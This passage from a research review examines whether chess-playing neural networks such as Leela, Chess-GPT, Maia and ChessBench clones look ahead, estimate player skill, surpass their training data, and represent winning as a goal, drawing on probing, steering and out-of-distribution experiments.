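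According to p.b., the two methods generalise differently. If no game in the training data included a bishop dropping back to block this checkmate, a network that looks ahead could still combine what it has learned about bishop moves and blocked checks, and reject the sacrifice. A network that recognises patterns might have learned that the bishop can reach h6, but would not have learned that this matters for the knight move.

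Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between learning patterns and learning an algorithm. A network could learn the sacrifice only for those exact squares, or also for their mirror image on the other side of the board. It could learn that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6, and apply this when a different piece lands there. It could learn that a bishop can block any rook checkmate. Each step makes the pattern more general, and with enough steps it becomes an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and argued that the attention heads are evidence of mechanisms the network uses across many positions.

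The shared heads are better evidence for Jenner's view than the patching results are. If Leela had learned only a collection of unrelated patterns, there would be no particular reason to expect information about so many different future moves to pass through the same connection. But p.b. also accepted that patterns could use general circuits, for example to compute whether a piece can reach a square. The remaining dispute is about whether Leela combines those circuits correctly in situations it has never seen.

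### A test with composed puzzles

p.b. looked for evidence in composed chess puzzles because their positions are often unlike those in normal games. From 193,704 puzzles on a German website, p.b. selected 1,895 that follow the normal rules and have exactly one winning first move. In 1,274 of them, White can force checkmate in fewer than ten of its own moves.

Without any search, Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the puzzles, even though a typical position has dozens of legal moves. p.b. then asked whether the network had found the win or only a promising move. A player who has seen a forced checkmate should be almost certain of winning, but Leela's average predicted chance of winning was only about 40% when it chose the right move, compared with about 30% when it chose a wrong one.

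The checkmate's length did not have the expected effect either. Leela chose the right first move more often when the checkmate was further away, even though longer lines are harder for people and for engines that search, because there is more to calculate. Its predicted chance of winning stayed near 40% at every length. p.b. suggested that short problems may have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever.

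Leela's predicted chance of winning also depended on the material on the board. Even in puzzles it solved, the prediction fell to almost zero when White was far enough behind in pieces, although a player who had seen the checkmate would ignore this deficit.

Leela may have found the whole winning line in only about 15% of the puzzles it solved. This rough estimate comes from the 40% average for those puzzles, assuming that the value head outputs 95% when the network has found the line and otherwise the same 30% as in the puzzles it fails. The true share could be lower, because the solved puzzles may have been better positions for White in other ways, or higher, if the value head makes poor use of what the rest of the network has computed.

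Jenner replied that the puzzles were probably too hard. Leela may not have worked out the solution to many of them, and may have found the first move partly by luck because it looked natural. The results would then be weak evidence about positions where the network does work out the solution. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve, so a correct answer from Leela was evidence that it had found something less obvious.

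This is a reasonable objection, because the two studies sampled very different positions. Jenner and colleagues required Leela to find all of the player's moves, while p.b. counted a puzzle as solved if only the first was right. In the Lichess puzzles, interfering with information about future moves also lowers the chance of winning that Leela's value head predicts. But Jenner accepts that Leela's look-ahead often fails on unfamiliar positions, where p.b. would expect a general algorithm to be most useful.

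p.b. had considered using a weaker network as a filter too, but expected critics to say that this would select puzzles that such networks are bad at. Applying both methods to one set of puzzles would help. Researchers could take composed problems in which Leela finds every move of the solution, and check whether its predicted chance of winning is high and whether the target square of the third move matters as much as it does in the Lichess set.

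### Where the two sides agree

By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was narrower than it first appeared. p.b. accepted that the results were consistent with Leela relying mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner did not accept p.b.'s stronger conclusion that the test rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success on puzzles.

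Jenner also conceded that the original results would not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning. Even a network that searches might do so using chess-specific rules, without ever representing the objective explicitly. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general search that someone could redirect toward a different goal.

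p.b.'s argument suggests a direct test, which would also show what imitation does by itself. Researchers could train two copies of ChessBench's cloned network, and remove from one training set every position where a particular kind of checkmate is available or about to become available. Both networks would still see plenty of examples of how the pieces involved move and give check. If the second network found the missing checkmate nearly as often as the first, it would have to be combining what it knew about individual moves. If it almost never found it, the first network's success would probably depend on having learned that pattern. Repeating the patching experiments on both networks would then show whether the target square of a future move can matter just as much in a network that only recognises familiar sequences.

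The result might depend on the clone's strength. Jenner told Filan that Leela's strength was the main reason to expect interesting computation inside it, and was less confident about weaker networks that learn from game records. The published ChessBench clone has only 9 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the Leela network in the look-ahead study. If researchers found no look-ahead in it, the reason could be its size as much as its training.

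## Does the network represent the player it imitates?

Nearly every player in a game database is trying to win, but some are much better than others. In the same position, a beginner may take a pawn and lose a knight that an expert would have saved. A network that predicts human moves will therefore do better if it can estimate the player's skill. Researchers can train a probe to look for this estimate because skill, unlike the aim of winning, varies from game to game.

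Other information about the player also helps predict their moves. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicts human moves substantially better when it also sees the seven previous positions, even though a perfect player could choose a move almost without knowing how the current position arose. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) gave a position-only network the last 20 moves, which raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points. Adding clock information raised it by another 2.38 points. Earlier moves can reveal a plan or a run of mistakes, and players who are short of time blunder more.

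### Chess-GPT's estimate of skill

Chess-GPT receives only the moves of a game, not the players' ratings, so it has to infer skill from how they play. To test whether it does, Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35 (a turn is one move by each side). The average error was 150 Elo points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap is modest partly because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close.

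Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one. The skill probe worked best on the final layer, while the board probe worked best around layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and some possible moves, separately estimates the player's skill, and then uses that estimate to help select a move.

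To test whether the network uses the estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The resulting skill vector can be added to the network's activations or subtracted from them as it plays. The network played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's weakest level, rated about 1300. In half the conditions, games started from the normal position, and in the other half they started after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of points the network scored, counting a draw as half a point.

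| Network and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops could reflect general damage to the network. Over 98% of the moves were still legal, which rules out the crudest kind of damage, but Karvonen reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size. The gains are more informative, because damage would be unlikely to produce them. They are small in games from the normal starting position and large in games that begin after random moves.

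According to Karvonen, the difference arises because a game that begins with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the skill vector recovers some of the ability that the network was not using.

This is good imitation but a poor way to win, since a player who wanted to win would play as well as possible however badly the game had begun. Some of the low score must come from the positions being unfamiliar or already lost, but the 26-point gain from adding one vector shows that the 16-layer network could have played much better than it did.

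### One network, eleven skill levels

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can hold the position fixed and change only the ratings. Jiao and colleagues used this to ask whether the network plays worse at low ratings because it no longer represents the facts that a good move depends on, or because it still represents them but uses them differently.

Maia-2 has 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and both players always had the same one. In each of the roughly one million positions used, the move it predicted at the lowest setting was a blunder that lowered the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. At some higher setting its prediction changed to the best move, and it did not change back at any setting above that.

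The facts about the board stayed almost equally easy to decode at every setting, as an earlier section described. They also stayed in nearly the same form, since probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest, compared with about 96% when the training and test settings matched. Losing track of threatened pieces therefore does not explain the blunders.

Retraining the final layer recovered most of the best moves, even at the lowest settings. This is the main evidence that Maia-2's earlier layers already contain the information needed to choose a better move. In positions where Maia-2 originally chose a worse move, retraining cut the share of moves that ignored the relevant threat or opportunity from 93.7% to 4.1%, and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%.

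But Jiao and colleagues retrained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions in which the best move dealt with that concept, so the choice of training positions revealed which fact mattered. If the concept is a threat to the piece on e4, for example, the layer can learn to do something about e4 whenever possible. On positions that depended on other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest settings. The steering experiment has a similar limitation, because the researchers strengthened features they already knew to be relevant. A single new layer trained without any indication of which fact matters might recover far fewer of the best moves.

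The experiments suggest that at low rating settings Maia-2 still computes the facts that the stronger move depends on, but nobody has shown that it ranks that move first and then suppresses it. The final layer is the same at every setting and does not receive the rating, so the activations that reach it must already favour the blunder. It would be evidence of suppression if the best move ranked first at an earlier stage and then fell behind only at low settings. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar in Leela, whose middle layers sometimes reach a solution that the later layers drop.

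At a low setting, Maia-2 might also look fewer moves ahead while still representing all of these facts about the current board. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning to future work.

### What a higher setting changes inside Maia-3

Maia-3 predicts human moves more accurately than any earlier network. Its largest version matched 57.1% of the moves in a test set of about 884,000 positions from Lichess blitz games. The previous best, a network over four times as large that also used search, matched 55.9%, and Maia-2 matched 52.0%. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) still described Maia-3 as the state of the art in October 2026.

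The network represents a rating *k* as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

skill input = (1 − k/5000) · weak + (k/5000) · strong

Moving from 700 to 2500 raises the share of the strong vector from 14% to 50%, and nothing else in the network changes.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), David Litman used this to see where in the network a move is computed. Litman studied the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. He removed the heads one at a time at 19 ratings and measured how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by the size of these changes. For example, if heads in layer 2 account for three quarters of the total change and heads in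 layer 6 for the rest, the centre of mass is 3.

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. According to the paper's step-by-step figures, more than half of the shift for knights, pawns and rooks came between 700 and 1100.

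Greater confidence in good moves does not explain the shift. Moves that simply lose a piece also shifted 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though they became less likely as the rating rose. Litman counted changes in either direction, so some of this shift could come from deeper heads that help reject the blunder. A version of the logit lens also supported the main result, since a fork's score reached 75% of its final value later in the network at higher ratings.

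For knight forks, the shift comes largely from a few heads. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same at every rating. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, contribute four to eight times as much at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and together account for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head often connects a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. This suggests that the network relies more at higher ratings on heads that seem to specialise in knight forks.

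The puzzle results don't fit well with Litman's comparison to human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in the same position, the solutions moved deeper by 0.15 layers in mate-in-one puzzles, 0.10 in mate-in-two and 0.12 in mate-in-three, with no clear trend. If deeper layers calculated further ahead, the solutions to longer mates should have moved more. Sacrifices, which often make sense only because of later moves, showed no extra shift.

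The shift is also less than one layer out of eight, and the experiment measured only attention heads, in one size of network. It doesn't show whether a head fails to detect a fork at low ratings or detects it but has little influence. Researchers could test this by copying the layer 5 head's output from a run at rating 2500 into a run at 700 and checking whether the network then prefers the fork.

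A skill setting can draw only on abilities that the network has. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in each position, added Stockfish's evaluations of them, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. For players rated above 3000, this cut the average prediction loss by 21.9%. Carlson reran the training without the engine's evaluations and attributes most of the gain to them. The gain was about 41% in positions where Maia-3's first choice failed tactically and the human avoided it. Elite players apparently calculate things that Maia-3 misses even when it receives their ratings, although this result is based on only 105 players. The gain was below 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but most of those positions had no engine evaluations, so this is weak evidence of how well Maia-3 captures their calculation.

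### Outplaying the players it learned from

An imitator can also play better than every player it learned from, which might seem to require an aim of its own. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess game records, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, defined as scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who produced the data.

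It happened only when the program chose moves at a low temperature. Temperature controls how the program turns the network's probabilities into a move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move with the probability the network gives it. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

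Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each goes wrong in a different one:

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Good move | Good move | Good move |
| 2 | Good move | Blunder | Good move | Good move |
| 3 | Good move | Good move | Blunder | Good move |

Each player finds the good move two times out of three. A perfect clone of the group gives the good move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at a temperature of 1 it plays the good move as often as each player does. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 to give 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 80% and 20%. Near 0, the clone plays the good move almost every time and outplays all three players.

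Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect clone at a temperature of 1 cannot have a higher expected score than the best player it imitates. Its probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

The procedure picks the most common move, regardless of which move wins. If the three players had been trying to lose, and each had accidentally played a good move in a different position, the procedure would produce a clone that lost more reliably than any of them. The clone's moves serve whatever aim the players share, but the clone doesn't need to represent that aim.

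The chess results mostly fit this explanation. For the network limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move, but it rose much more in some positions, as expected if lowering the temperature mainly removes occasional blunders. The network limited to 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not varied enough, and found that players in that dataset agreed with one another more often in common positions. In their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but this relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

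Two details complicate the result. The comparison with human players is indirect, because the networks earned their ratings against Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against Maia bots. The networks also did not learn from moves alone, because the game records included the results. This affects another of the paper's findings, that positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together in a map of the network's activations. The network might have learned this pattern from moves, but it also had to predict how each game ended.

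### When averaging stops working

Majority choice fails when players share a mistake. If two of the three players blunder in the same way, the blunder is the clone's most likely move, and lowering the temperature makes the clone play it more often. To the extent that Maia-2's predictions are accurate, Jiao and colleagues' dataset contains over a million such positions, in which the weakest players' most likely move is a serious mistake.

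Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied these limits outside chess. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and trained language models on text from simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This works because the right answers agree and the wrong ones are spread over many alternatives.

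A model can outperform all the experts it imitates, even when they share misconceptions, if each expert writes mostly about what they know. The right answer is then more common in the data even if most experts would get it wrong. Something similar could happen in chess if players who understand a type of endgame aim for it and so supply most of the examples.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer because each combined facts known to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on common answers. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. A chess network might similarly combine a mating pattern from one group of players with a sacrifice from another. None of these three routes requires the model to have a goal. The researchers say their framework does not cover the discovery of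 new skills.

If a network corrected a mistake that all its players made, averaging could not explain the correction. Neither could faithful imitation, since the training loss rewards predicting the mistake. To look for such corrections, researchers could take a network like Maia-3, which has a skill rating as an input, and train it only on players rated below 1500. They could then find tactics that those players almost always miss and set the rating to 2000. If the network found the tactics, it would be doing more than repeating the most common move. It might be combining familiar patterns, looking ahead or estimating which moves lead to wins. To conclude that it had a goal, researchers would also have to show that the same abilities could serve a different goal.

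### Skill is not an aim

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a policy into a reward and a planner, and skill belongs to the planner. The skill estimate found in Chess-GPT therefore shows that the network represents something about the player, but not that it represents what the player wants.

In Jiao and colleagues' positions, changing Maia-2's skill setting changes which move is most likely. This could not happen under the simplest model of skill, the exp(Q/t) rule, in which every player values the moves correctly and a weaker player just has a higher temperature *t*. Under that rule, the best move is the most likely one at every temperature. Maia-2 has therefore learned the particular mistakes that weaker players make, rather than adding different amounts of randomness to one correct set of values. If changing the skill setting had the same effect as changing *t*, that would be good evidence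 that the network contains a shared set of action-values.

Those mistakes could come from a model of an agent who wants to win but misjudges the position. They could equally come from habits, such as taking free pieces and overlooking distant threats, that grow stronger or weaker with the rating. Litman's results fit the second explanation at least as well, since raising the rating increases the influence of specialised heads.

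Networks can also follow settings that nobody would call a goal, such as a playing style. Badanin's network, CHSM8, receives a written description of a style. When the prompt told it to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of games, up from 13%. It had learned how people with that style play. Badanin also tried a prompt to attack at all costs and sacrifice material, and found that a drop in playing strength could not show whether the network was following the instruction or just playing badly. Similarly, subtracting Chess-GPT's skill vector makes it lose, but the losses don't show whether it is trying to lose or just making weak moves.

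Unlike castling queenside more often, playing better in strange positions requires finding good moves, so the gain after random moves is evidence that Chess-GPT's skill vector controls access to general chess ability. The vector is still a setting for how well the network plays, and the evidence so far does not show that the network represents its players as wanting to win. Testing for that would require games in which skill and aim vary separately, including games that strong players deliberately lost. Representing the two separately would help a network trained on these games predict moves, and researchers could then check whether it can combine high skill with the aim of losing.

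## Does it still play to win when positions or rules change?

A player who acts only from habit and one who wants to win can make the same moves in ordinary games, but changing the game can reveal the difference. A list of directions to the airport stops working when a road closes, while a navigation program finds another route. Similarly, a network that represents winning as its goal should try other ways to win when the familiar ones fail.

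However, a player can have the goal of winning and still fail because it lacks the skill or hasn't learned a rule. A bad result in a strange position is evidence that the player lacks this goal only if researchers can rule out those explanations.

### Won games that go unfinished

ChessBench's value-trained program needed Stockfish's help on Lichess because it sometimes failed to finish won games. In one example from Ruoss and colleagues, their 9-million-parameter network played White against a human with a blitz rating of 2145. The network could have forced checkmate in three moves, starting with a knight check on h6, but it played a knight check on d6, which forces checkmate in five.

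Both moves had the same value in the training data. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a win percentage of 100%, regardless of the number of moves. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw, or even lose if it blundered.

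Golderg considers this a fundamental failing. He argues that the model can maximise the winning probability of a single move but has no notion of a plan, of getting closer to victory, or of what it means to win. With two rooks against a lone king, nearly every move keeps the win, so the model could shuffle its rooks forever, which no grandmaster would do.

The practical problem is real, but it doesn't show that the network has no notion of winning. The labels gave the two knight checks equal value, so even a network that learned them perfectly would have no reason to prefer the faster one. A label of 100% is correct if Stockfish plays the rest of the game. It is too high for a player who makes mistakes, because every extra move is another chance to go wrong. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a study of general-purpose language models playing Chinese chess, gives a simple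 formula for this. If a player goes wrong with probability ε on each move, the chance of completing a line of H moves is roughly

(1 − ε)^H

If the chance of a mistake on each move (ε) is 5%, the chance of playing every move correctly is about 86% for three moves and 77% for five. A fallible player who cared only about winning should therefore choose the shorter mate. In the Chinese chess study, Google's Gemini found the reference first move in 45.1% of won positions but went on to win only 22.1%. According to the paper, the formula is incomplete because mistakes on successive moves are not independent.

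Programs that search for wins can also take longer than necessary to win. In a forum thread called *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reported that Leela, with search on, gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. Once the 50-move rule threatened to make the game a draw, it played well and won. A player who values a slow win as highly as a quick one has no reason to hurry. In another thread, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, a contributor wrote in 2020 that Leela's endgame results were already quite good and the games "just ugly". The contributor mentioned a new output, the predicted number of moves left, as a way to get quicker results. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* addressed the same problem by giving less weight to results far in the future, though the benefit remains unclear. A slow win is therefore weak evidence about a player's aims,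 and repeated failure to win would be more informative.

Golderg expects the argument to carry over easily to networks trained on moves. For ChessBench it partly does. The best-move labels come from the same win percentages, with ties broken arbitrarily, so when several moves force checkmate, the label can be any of them. The moves the clone learns to imitate therefore also switch between plans. This problem comes from the dataset rather than from cloning. A clone trained on a teacher that always took the shortest mate could learn to finish games, though it might do so by following fixed rules, which a commenter on Golderg's essay noted are enough for the two-rook checkmate.

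*Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that the Leela network, which learned from game results as well as by copying a search, already converts winning positions well when it plays without search. Its accuracy on checkmates in four was 77%. A short period of further training on the results of its own searchless games raised this to 81%, so training directly on winning helped a little. A version trained further on puzzles alone improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play, which suggests that the ability to find a win when one exists is partly separate from the ability to win games.

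*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) tested whether a network needs to be told the goal. Its training examples included a sentence telling the language model that it was a grandmaster and that its goal was checkmate. The paper also tested models trained without this sentence on problems where a single move gives check or checkmate, and concluded that they learn the objective from the games rather than from the instruction. The result shows that the sentence was unnecessary. But players who can give checkmate nearly always do, so a model that had only learned to copy this habit would produce the same result. The test also counted an ordinary check as a success.

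### A cloned network on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) provide the most direct evidence about pure imitation in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network only on ChessBench's best-move labels, with 270 million parameters, as many as ChessBench's strongest player. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn promotes, and made up about 0.4% of the data. They then tested the network on these positions and on even stranger ones, without filtering out illegal moves.

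| Test positions | Move is legal | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

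The network's grasp of the rules carried over well to the unfamiliar puzzles. It made only four illegal moves, all involving a pinned piece, which cannot move because it shields its own king. It correctly handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece. In one of the four failures, it tried to move its pinned queen to g2, which would have been checkmate without the pin. Someone eager to win might make this mistake, but the network could also have made it by following a familiar mating pattern without accounting for the pin.

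The network found the whole solution in 54.7% of unfamiliar puzzles, close to its rate of 58.8% in ordinary ones. In other positions with extra pieces, it agreed with Stockfish much less often than usual. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a puzzle usually has only one good move, which makes agreement easier.

Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of whether the network is still playing to win. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, and the choice among forced mates in the ChessBench labels was arbitrary. In the most extreme case, the last row of the table, White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, so most moves that avoid stalemate should keep the win. The network rarely picked a move that Stockfish ranked highly, but Mészáros and colleagues scored only one move per position. Playing these positions to the end would be a better test. No ordinary game has ten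 white knights, so a network that still gave checkmate would be reaching a familiar result in an unfamiliar way.

In full games on Lichess, the clone earned a rating of 1550 at bullet, the fastest common time control, and 1493 at blitz. The value-trained network of the same size reached 2299 against bots. The gap can't be attributed to cloning alone, because the clone also saw about a sixteenth as many training examples and evaluated each position only once.

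The clone also drew 41% of its bullet games. Mészáros and colleagues say that opponents can easily draw by repeating the position three times. The clone sees only the current board and always plays its most probable move, so it makes the same choice whenever a position recurs. But the draw rate doesn't show how many of these draws came from winning positions and how many from level ones. A direct test would start the clone from clearly winning positions against a strong defender and count its wins.

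### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the same goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

Mészáros and colleagues played the clone against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games against each. For Horde, they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that handles chess variants. The clone also played on Lichess.

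| Game | Move is legal | Points scored against engines | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 61% | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 1178 | 8.4% |

Against the engines, the clone was clearly weaker at Chess960 than at standard chess, falling from third of six to fifth. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so poor opening moves cannot explain the drop. On Lichess, however, the clone's ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because humans also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

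The Lichess opponents also differed between the two formats. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the standard bullet games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent rating was 1572 in standard bullet and 2041 in Chess960. ChessBench's strongest player had a far higher rating against humans than against bots, so the mix of opponents could hide a real decline, and the engine matches are the fairer comparison.

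This decline does not necessarily mean that the clone lacks winning as a goal, because a network with a built-in preference for winning also declined. Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter action-value network at Chess960 against bots, and its rating fell from 2054 to 1539. The code that picks its moves did not change, so its preference for winning stayed the same while its predictions got worse. The clone's decline could have the same cause, so Chess960 mainly tests how far a network's skill generalises.

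In Horde, Black's goal changes too. Mészáros and colleagues report that the clone learned as Black that capturing pieces is advantageous, and that it played better with this new goal than as White with the old one. They write that it won 76 of 250 games as Black, but their table of results implies that 76 was its total for both colors, with 45 wins as Black (18%) and 31 as White (12%). That total matches the overall score of 15%.

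Even this difference is not evidence that the clone adopted a new goal. Black was the easier side, winning about 61% of the games the engines played against one another. Taking undefended pawns is also a good habit in ordinary chess, and the clone's input didn't indicate that the goal had changed.

Playing White is in some ways the better test, because the goal is still checkmate but the player has to reach it with pawns and whatever they promote to. The clone won only 11 of 50 games as White against the weakest engine, and it chose an illegal move on about one turn in 19. The position is so unfamiliar that the losses could come from a weak grasp of the rules, a lack of skill or the absence of a goal, and the results don't show which.

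### Human concepts in shuffled positions

A second study of Chess960, also from October 2025, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Lomasov and colleagues had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions with six strategic concepts, 40 positions for each. They trained probes on a network's activations in standard chess positions and tested them on the Chess960 positions. One type of probe recognised knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) with 83.6% accuracy in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.9%.

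Across six concepts and three types of probe, Lomasov and colleagues' results show an average drop in accuracy of under 8 percentage points, with drops of 10 points or more in only four of the 18 results. This is smaller than the 10–20% overall drop they describe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, not abstract understanding.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mészáros and colleagues emphasise that their network followed the rules and still solved puzzles, but they also found that it played worse in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues studied a different network, the one that learned action-values, and measured how easily human concepts could be read from it, not how it moved. The two measures can give different results because a network can play a good move without encoding the concept a human would use to explain it.

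The fall in accuracy may also come from the probes, which were trained on one collection of standard positions. Experts chose the Chess960 positions separately, so the two sets could differ in more than the starting arrangement. Training the same probes on the raw board would show how much of the drop comes from the positions themselves.

### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

A network can play mostly legal moves and still not know the rules well. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language models on lists of chess moves, then played against them with an opponent designed to provoke illegal moves. On each turn, the opponent plays the legal move that makes an illegal reply from the model most likely. A model is sound if it never makes an illegal move, whatever legal moves came before.

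None of the 24 models was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. The opponent forced one of these, trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, into an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with ten moves from its training data and 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in about half the games after the random openings, compared with 11% after openings from the training data.

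Balogh and Jelasity suspect that models trained on good games seem sound because they concentrate on a few strong moves in familiar positions. They also note that predicting the next move does not teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because good players make neither. This matters for goals too, because a clone might avoid giving away its queen and moving a bishop like a rook only because experts don't do either, without representing that the first loses the game and the second breaks the rules.

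These models have a harder task than the clone that Mészáros and colleagues trained, because they must work out the board from the list of moves. They may play some illegal moves because they lose track of a piece, but Balogh and Jelasity found that this was often not the reason. When an opponent tried to confuse a probe's readout of the board, only 19% of the Lichess model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read out. In most cases, the readout was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the model played it anyway.

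Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal influence on the moves. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's finding that editing Chess-GPT's internal board changed its moves. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the final layer, while Karvonen's board probe worked best several layers earlier. The information in the final layer may be left over from earlier computation.

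An illegal move shows a gap in a player's knowledge of the game rather than the player's goal. A beginner who tries to give checkmate with a pinned queen wants to win but has overlooked a rule. Legal play doesn't show that a player has a goal either, since the Othello network learned to play legally from random games. A test for a goal therefore needs positions where the network knows the rules and has the necessary skill, but where its habits and the goal favour different moves.

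### Teaching a network to cooperate

Helpmates come close to providing such positions. In these composed problems, the two sides cooperate to get one of them, usually Black, checkmated. The pieces move as usual and the final position is an ordinary checkmate, but Black's normal habits, such as protecting the king and taking free pieces, are often mistakes.

p.b., who argued that Leela recognises multi-move patterns, proposed training Leela further on help mates. If Leela has a general procedure for looking ahead, it should adapt quickly, because it can apply the same procedure to the new task. If it relies mainly on patterns from competitive play, many of them will be useless and it should need much more training. No result from this experiment appears to have been published.

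p.b. expected the outcome to be difficult to interpret, and Jenner's prediction shows why. Jenner expected Leela to learn help mates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition than to search. Any chess network already knows how the pieces move, and one that has seen many games may also recognise typical checkmates. An untrained network has to learn all of this from the beginning.

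As with value probes, a better comparison for ChessBench's clone would be a network of the same design trained to predict random legal moves. Researchers could train both on the same help mates and compare their accuracy on White's and Black's moves separately. White still tries to give checkmate, so the clone could do better on White's moves from familiar mating patterns alone. An advantage on Black's moves would be more interesting, because the expert's habits often lead to the wrong move for Black.

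The amount of training would matter too. With thousands of examples, the clone could learn a new set of habits for Black. If it needed only a few dozen, and then solved helpmates unlike any it had trained on, that would be much better evidence that it had redirected an existing procedure toward a new aim.

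## Has anyone found the goal itself inside a network?

No published study appears to have found a representation of winning as the goal in a network that learned chess only from moves. It is hard even to look for one using ordinary chess games.

Nearly every player in those games is trying to win. If every label is "wants to win", a probe can reach perfect accuracy by always outputting that label, whatever the network contains.

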